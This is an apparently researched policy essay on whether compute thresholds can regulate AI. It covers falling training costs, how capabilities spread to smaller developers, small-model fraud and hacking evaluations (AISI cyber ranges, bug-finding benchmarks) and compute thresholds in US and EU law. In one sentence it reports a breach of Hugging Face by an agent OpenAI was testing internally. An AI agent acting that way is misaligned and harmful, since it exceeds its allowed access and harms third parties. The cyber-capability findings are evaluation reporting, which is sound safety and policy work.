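Software progress has probably helped small training runs much less than the headline figures suggest. At 3 times a year, six years of progress would reduce the compute needed 729-fold, but the experiment at 10^19 FLOP found only a 15-fold reduction. Ho and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that their results were not compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones. Their formula implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, but their data contained no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

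But scale dependence doesn't explain everything. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than innovations that need larger runs. Scher's estimates of the fall also compare models that developers trained, not hypothetical LSTMs. The MIT study accounts for a fall of only 2.23 times a year between 2012 and 2023, and it did not test better data or training after the main run.

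### How long a bound lasts

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(r)

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how long the requirement would take to fall to three lower levels. The last level is about what one A100 chip can perform in a year at 40 percent of its top speed.

| Fall per year | 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 4 × 10^21 FLOP |
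|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 3.0 years | 4.4 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 A100s for about three months at 40 percent of their top speed, while a run of 10^23 FLOP would occupy only 100 A100s for the same time. A government could find the larger project much more easily. Peter Barnett argues that regulation based on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

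Ho's 80 percent interval for the rate, 2 to 50 times a year, puts a thousandfold fall in the compute needed anywhere from 1.8 to 10 years away. A regulator who sets a threshold using the old figure of 3 times a year may expect it to last about twice as long as Ho's best guess implies.

Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3 times a year. Combined with software progress of 3 times a year, this would cut the price of a capability by a factor of 3.9 each year. The price would then fall a thousandfold in about 5 years, compared with 6.3 years from software progress alone. Faster chips also reduce the number a developer needs. Even with the same chips, though, software progress at that rate means a model that required 10,000 Nvidia H100s in 2022 would have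 required about 1,000 two years later.

These calculations assume a constant rate. The rate could slow if developers run out of good text or exhaust the easiest efficiency gains, or speed up as AI systems do more AI research. In a comment reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could test many kinds of data improvement simply by training models and comparing the results.

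Some researchers expect this to create a feedback loop like the one Davidson added to Cotra's model. In the usual model, progress accelerates if doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Estimates of that return are uncertain and fall on both sides of the threshold. Many assume that software efficiency triples each year, so a higher rate would make acceleration look more likely. But if much of the past gain depended on larger training runs, research alone contributed less than the estimates assume. Ho thinks the need for compute will probably limit the loop, though he sees a roughly 15 percent chance that efficiency rises 100,000-fold within a year. That would reduce a requirement of 10^26 FLOP to 10^21. For this reason, some proposals would limit research as well as training compute.

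### Who reaches a capability, and when

Small developers may not catch up with large ones as compute requirements fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given level of capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including those already ahead, can train a better model with the same budget.

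The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that.

An example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose that a leading company can afford 10^26 FLOP, a smaller company 10^24 and a university group 10^22. Suppose also that better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year. Dangerous capability X requires 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and a more dangerous capability Y requires 10^28. The leading company can reach X immediately, the smaller company after two years and the university group after four. By the time the smaller company can reach X, the leading company can reach Y.

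In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the delay between the first developer to reach a capability and the next the critical period. It gives governments time to test the leading models and prepare defenses before many others have the same capability. For a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute, the delay is about 4.2 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, 2 years if it falls by a factor of 10, and 1.1 years if it falls by a factor of 60.

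The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of improvements at the same time and that nobody uses anyone else's models. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the delay. Innovations that save more compute at larger scale also favor them. Distillation shortens the delay, because it lets a smaller developer benefit from compute that the leader has already used.

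A leader's advantage also matters less when further improvement stops being useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits had passed 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so later entrants could catch up with the leaders. Similarly, an attacker does not need the best model if a weaker one is capable enough to cause a particular harm.

The leader's better model may be able to prevent that harm for some tasks but not others. Pilz and colleagues suggest that advanced models could find and help fix software weaknesses before weaker models exploit them. But in biology, even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

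The critical period ends immediately if a leading developer publishes its model's parameters, because anyone who downloads them can use the capability with only enough compute to run the model, rather than train one.

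## What small models can do: cyberattacks, fraud and biological design

For some harms, running a suitable model takes very little compute. A scam or disinformation campaign consists largely of text, images and recorded speech, which small models produce well. Cyberattacks are harder, but an attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by running it longer. Models that design proteins or genomes are trained on different data and need a separate compute bound.

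### Fraud and disinformation on a single chip

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much compute several such campaigns would need using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, based the estimates on real cases: a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum, a 2015 email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million, phone scams that use cloned voices, and blackmail with fake nude images. Puri measured the operations a chip performs to generate each text, image or audio clip, multiplied that by the number of items, and varied the assumptions at random to get a range.

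The rule of 2N operations per token gives a sense of the scale. If a model with 7 billion parameters wrote 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each, it would use

2 × (7 × 10^9) × 65,000 × 75 ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP

An A100 at full speed could do this in under four minutes. It would take much longer in practice, because chips generating text spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, but the original campaign lasted two weeks. Puri finds that one Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017, is enough for much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

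These estimates are upper bounds on the compute needed to generate the material, and they exclude the other things a campaign needs. The email estimate assumes the attacker already controls corporate email accounts. The Twitter estimate leaves out the work of running thousands of accounts without the company noticing. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough, though some studies of human subjects suggest they often are. In one study, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In two others, people recognized fake faces and synthetic voices only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

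Lowering compute thresholds far enough to stop such campaigns would also stop a lot of ordinary work. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, which is more than the Twitter campaign. Puri also claims that every legitimate workload in the study needs more compute than every campaign, but this doesn't fit the paper's own figure of at most 10^14 FLOP for a day of call-center transcription.

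The paper's other main evidence is that small models are catching up with larger ones. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores over six benchmarks of reasoning, math, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took all the models that had passed a given average and found the size at the 25th percentile, so a quarter of them were smaller. For an average of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The paper is dated January 2026, but Puri last accessed its web sources in May 2025, so the year probably ended around then.

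Training compute does not necessarily fall in proportion to model size. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, which has over 20 times as many parameters. Training a small model for longer uses more compute once, but everyone who runs it afterward, including criminals, needs less compute than they would for a larger model.

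Benchmark scores are also a poor proxy for harm. None of the six tests involves deceiving anyone, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to do well on them. The scores could overstate the danger if a model with inflated scores writes unconvincing emails, or understate it if a model is good enough for a scam long before it can answer hard science questions.

### Using inference compute in place of training compute

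Breaking into a network takes many steps, and a model that makes one mistake can get stuck. But a user can give the model a larger token budget without increasing its training compute. The model can then reason at greater length, run programs, read the results, notice its mistakes and start again.

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to make repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

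1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 14 attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and 45 give a 90 percent chance. The user has to be able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy when the goal is to get into a computer. If the model lacks a skill the task requires, the chance of success is zero and repetition doesn't help.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how longer runs affect success on private hacking tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average. AISI gives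 the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5 points for each of 4.6 doublings, and at that rate, each further 5 points would double the cost of a run.

AISI also runs longer tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network with 32 steps between the starting point and the goal, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no technical skill from the user. Newer models did much better with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus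 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

The token limit can therefore determine whether a model appears dangerous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete 80 percent of hacking tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they do equally well on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that none could finish it.

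Extra inference compute only partly makes up for less training compute, because more capable models gain the most from it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones before reaching the 100-million-token limit, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it.

The benefit of extra compute also depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code. Within computer security, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more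 per task raised success on an attack benchmark but brought no meaningful improvement on a defense benchmark.

### Small models and known bugs

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether cheaper models could recognize two of these flaws. Fort works for AISLE, a security company that has its own AI system for finding bugs and argues that such systems matter more than the models they use.

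Fort gave eight inexpensive models the section of the FreeBSD operating system's code that contained a 17-year-old bug. All eight spotted the bug, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. Only one of the eight fully explained a subtler bug in another operating system. Fort later showed models the corrected FreeBSD code, and only one recognized in every run that the bug was gone. The others' success on the faulty code is therefore weaker evidence that they can detect bugs, because a model that calls all code faulty would also have passed that test.

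*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort's models were given the relevant code and hints about what to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had to search on its own. AISLE's *System Over Model* responds with a simple program that has small models scan an entire codebase, and reports that a model with 3.6 billion active parameters found the FreeBSD bug this way too. *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026), by a researcher outside AISLE, describes similar results from commercial models and the open-weight GLM 5.1 in a custom workflow.

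*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), AISLE's largest test, covers 95 bugs that AISLE's own system had found in eight open-source projects. Ten cheap models each scanned the code four times. The best found 65 of the bugs, and the one with 3.6 billion active parameters found 40. A single scan found only about two-thirds as many bugs as four did. Twelve scans divided among three inexpensive models found 70 bugs for $66, compared with 65 bugs for $128 from four scans by the best single model. But the researchers told the models which files to check, between one and seven for each bug, and this did much of the searching for them.

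Recognizing a bug is also easier than using it. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave small models descriptions of ten known bugs and asked for an input that would crash each program. Every version they tested, down to one with 4 billion parameters, solved most of the six easier tasks. The four harder ones required a model with 27 billion parameters. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the model identified the right part of the code and the right cause, but in the failed runs it could not turn that knowledge into a working input. Even a working input only crashes the program, which is well short of taking control of it.

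Together, the 360 runs took about 100 hours on one graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. That is far more memory than a gaming card has, but a compressed version of a 27-billion-parameter model, with each parameter rounded to 4 bits, takes only 14 gigabytes. The compressed version succeeded in 19 of its 30 runs, compared with 18 for the uncompressed version.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

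In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 74 percent in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, which was far too large for such a card, had scored 75 percent seven months earlier.

Epoch AI warns that the lag may be longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found evidence of such tuning among open models of all sizes. They trailed the best closed models by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

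On hacking tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A later estimate by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range. These models are much too large for a gaming card, but criminals could rent computers to run them cheaply. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attack on a cyber range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models they roughly match on narrower hacking tasks.

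### Attacks that still need the newest models

Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows that the strongest attack capabilities are not yet available in models whose parameters are public. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at developing exploits (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The evaluators had given it a foothold in the network, which was vulnerable by design.

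The models differ more on Zero Energy, another simulated company network, which AISI built to be harder, with stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168, for 73 million tokens over 15 hours.

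If that model had a trillion active parameters (an illustrative figure), processing those tokens would take about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Many criminals could afford that. They would have much more trouble training such a model or getting around the safeguards on a closed one, which were off in AISI's tests. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, criminals will soon be able to download a comparable model instead.

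Even the newest models might fail against a real company. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

### Protein and genome models

Language models can give advice about biology, while biological design models propose molecules. Design models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or from the letters of DNA. Most need much less compute than a leading language model because they don't have to learn everything else that people write about. A chatbot might tell a novice what to do next, but a design model is useful mainly to someone who can already choose a goal, judge the output and make the molecule.

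President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI therefore required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The largest biological models exceed that threshold, but some of the most useful ones do not. The table uses the developer's figure for ESM3, an Epoch AI estimate for AlphaFold 2 and the 6ND rule for the two Evo models.

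| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts protein structures | 3 × 10^21 | 1/30 |
| Evo (2024) | Predicts and generates DNA | 1 × 10^22 | 1/10 |
| ESM3 (2024) | Designs proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Predicts and generates DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times |

The best argument for the threshold is that a developer can calculate training compute before there is a model to test. Larger models also tend to predict sequences better than smaller ones of the same design. But a model can greatly advance biology with far less compute than the threshold. AlphaFold 2 was trained with a thirtieth of that amount, and two of its developers received a share of a Nobel Prize for it.

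Risk in this field also depends heavily on the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing dangerous ones. Including them would have barely changed the training compute. Under a threshold based on compute alone, the two versions would count as equally risky, and both as riskier than a smaller model trained only on dangerous viruses.

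The biological threshold does not cover general-purpose models, because they learn mainly from text. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion parameters per token. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

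Someone who knows how to fix a failed experiment may still be unable to carry one out. In the laboratory trial that CSIS describes, access to AI made no significant difference. Puri, who warns about small models in general, notes that someone with an AI-generated design for a virus would still need a laboratory to make it. Running a model for longer is also likely to help less in biology than in hacking. The result of a step in a cyberattack is often available within seconds, but a biological experiment can take days or weeks, and each new attempt uses up materials as well as compute.

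## Compute thresholds in law

Several laws impose duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The usual thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, in American laws and bills. Lawmakers mostly use them to decide whose models a government should examine first. The thresholds don't mark where danger begins, since much smaller models can already run a fraud campaign or design a protein.

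### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, explain how they protected the models' parameters from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The order required the Commerce Department to write a fuller technical definition and used 10^26 in the meantime.

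The order's threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the order applied only to future models. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first released model above the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

In December 2023, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. This was about half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the threshold covered the leading model from the start. Both thresholds reflect the size of the largest training runs of the time, not a measurement of how much compute a dangerous capability needs.

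California enacted a compute threshold on its second attempt. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, originally set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Legislators then added a requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million, and extended the bill to anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, questioning whether regulation should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

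New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Without such a clause, a student model could fall outside the law because its own training uses far less compute than the threshold.

| Law or bill | Compute trigger | Money trigger | Status in December 2026 |
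|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Over 10^26 operations | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10^26 operations | Compute costing over $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Signed |
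| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending for the heavier duties | Pending |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | None | Compute costing over $100 million, and revenue of at least $500 million | Pending |

The laws also need to specify which operations count. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only the main training run, because later training usually added about 1 percent and never more than about 14 percent in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. That advice was soon out of date, as xAI reported using about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the main run. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is above California's threshold, but would be below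 it if only the main run counted.

### What the EU presumes, and what a developer can rebut

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on.

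A developer can contest the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Suppose a company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP inefficiently and produced a model far weaker than the leading ones. It could submit test results to show this, and the Commission would accept or reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Act lists factors for the Commission to consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A designated model is subject to the same duties as one above the threshold. The threshold therefore mainly shifts the burden of proof from the Commission, which must show that a model below it belongs with the most advanced ones, to the developer, which must show that a model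 above it is an exception.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Such changes matter because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models, while the threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. As the best models use more training compute, a developer just over the threshold has a stronger argument that its model is no longer among the most advanced.

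American thresholds are more rigid. SB 53 does not let any official designate a smaller model. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under that version, the Secretary could not suspend a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever its capabilities. The threshold would therefore limit the government's power to stop a dangerous model as well as select models for scrutiny, and it is not accurate enough to set that limit.

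### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend its use because regulators must choose which models to examine before knowing what the models can do, and few other measures are available that early. For example, a developer planning to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens can use the 6ND rule to estimate that training will take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but it can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists.

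Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips the developer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data.

A compute threshold also exempts most developers. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million and a run of 10^26 about $170 million. Universities and most startups spend far less. Pistillo and colleagues add that even where no statute mentions compute, a judge might treat an unusually large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen unexpected capabilities.

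Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are hard to evade, because using less compute generally produces a less capable and therefore less risky model. Their argument holds for large cuts but not for small ones. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, cutting the planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to just under 10^26 would increase the model's excess loss by only about 3 percent.

### Hooker's objection

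Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these laws in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed threshold. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Training Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, and training the Llama model took about a fifth of that.

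Hooker argues that scaling laws do not justify the thresholds, because they predict a model's average error and not which skills it will acquire. Developers can also improve a finished model with methods that add little or nothing to its compute count. If governments keep thresholds, Hooker wants them to adjust the thresholds as new models are released and to include other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the thresholds' purpose. A harmless model that crosses the line undergoes an evaluation and perhaps some paperwork, and the results determine whether it needs restrictions. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, adds that dropping thresholds would mean testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, which large companies could afford but many startups could not.

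These replies are convincing about large models that turn out to be harmless, but less so about small models that turn out to be dangerous, because nobody examines a model that falls below the threshold. How much this matters depends on how often a dangerous capability first appears in such a model.

### What has appeared above and below the lines

So far, the leading companies' largest models have usually been the first to show dangerous capabilities. The models that completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in 2026 were OpenAI's, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview found the thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Neither company has published its training compute, but leading models now use roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If these models used about that much, both the American and the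 European thresholds would have covered them.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the company applied the safeguards it reserves for models that might help a novice cause severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do so. Epoch AI's comparison with Grok 4 implies that GPT-5 took about 10^26 FLOP to train. Given the error in such estimates, the model may have been above or below the American threshold.

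GPT-5 would have fallen below a threshold based on the previous year's expectations. Transformer had suggested a line between GPT-4's compute and whatever GPT-5 would use. The earlier pattern of 100-fold increases pointed to 2 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5, so a line halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale would have been at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about twice what GPT-5 seems to have needed.

Models below the European threshold have matched earlier models above it. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule. It scored 88.5 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 86.4 percent for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and used six times as much compute.

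OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, is more worrying because it nearly matched the company's best closed model on laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI reported that training it took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. If the chips ran at 40 percent of top speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

Compute thresholds have worked better for detecting when a capability first appears than for tracking its spread. In laboratory knowledge, models trained with less compute soon caught up with the first models to have the capability.

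### Raising or lowering the line

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as spending grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that developers will have trained 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90 percent intervals). Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and developers had announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace the total would reach about 115 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast range, but Kumar and Manning expected the pace to increase. Public counts probably also miss some models, because companies disclose less than they used to.

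A regulator with a small staff might respond by raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler list other reasons to raise it, such as evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless. But they also give a reason to lower it, since better algorithms make the same compute more dangerous. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 achieves what would have taken 10^29 FLOP with the methods of October 2023. Even if it falls only threefold a year, the same run achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer can now stay under the 2023 threshold with a model far more capable than any that existed when Biden signed the order.

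Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator looking for new capabilities can raise it as the largest training runs grow, but one tracking everyone who has a known capability has to lower it as the compute required falls. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it would also exempt older models solely because larger ones had been trained.

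Congress has considered procedures that make lowering compute thresholds difficult or impossible. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could only raise them. A 2025 bill would have let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the new definition would have needed a joint resolution of Congress to take effect. If software progress is near the central estimates, the threshold could be out of date before Congress voted.

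### The dispute in late 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal law on frontier AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for the law, including independent auditors with the same access as employees and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to train the next one, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

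Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also wants companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model. That duty needs a trigger that everyone can apply before training. Planned compute or planned spending would work, but the model's test results and revenue would not, because they aren't available yet.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected the same day to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes, he argued that a cutoff at one-hundredth of the leading models' compute would cover developers of much less capable systems. Compliance costs would then burden small companies most and help the largest ones, which can easily afford them.

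Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a poor way to find new capabilities when the leading developers use 10^27. He also has a point about costs, since an annual audit is a significant expense for a company whose training run cost $17 million. But if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, a developer with 10^25 FLOP will match today's leading models in about two years. With a lower threshold, regulators would know about those developers before that happens. Whether that is worth the burden depends on what the law requires of developers, and registering costs much less than an audit.

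The FRONTIER Act limits the burden by adding revenue and spending thresholds to the compute threshold. As introduced, it would require every developer above 10^26 operations to publish a safety report on each new model and report serious incidents. Only companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish safety plans and undergo annual audits. Companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would face continuous assessment by a licensed outside organization. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier draft differed from the state laws by including a revenue test in the basic definition of a frontier developer.

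The higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $5 billion developing a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would avoid the audits.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of operations. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system if training it cost over $100 million at cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it the year before. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that every new system would therefore start out exempt, though its first day may be its most dangerous. The bill followed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent that OpenAI was testing internally. The agent used an unreleased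 model, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others.

A cost test has the advantage that a company's accountants can apply it. At the illustrative prices above, $100 million buys about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the other American thresholds. But that amount grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year as chips get cheaper, according to the estimate cited earlier. A fixed compute threshold exempts more capable models each year, and a fixed cost threshold therefore does so even faster.

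Two stronger bills appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. Under both, the decision to allow a model would depend on examining the model itself, as Hooker and others who share that view want. But the government would still need a way to choose which models to examine.

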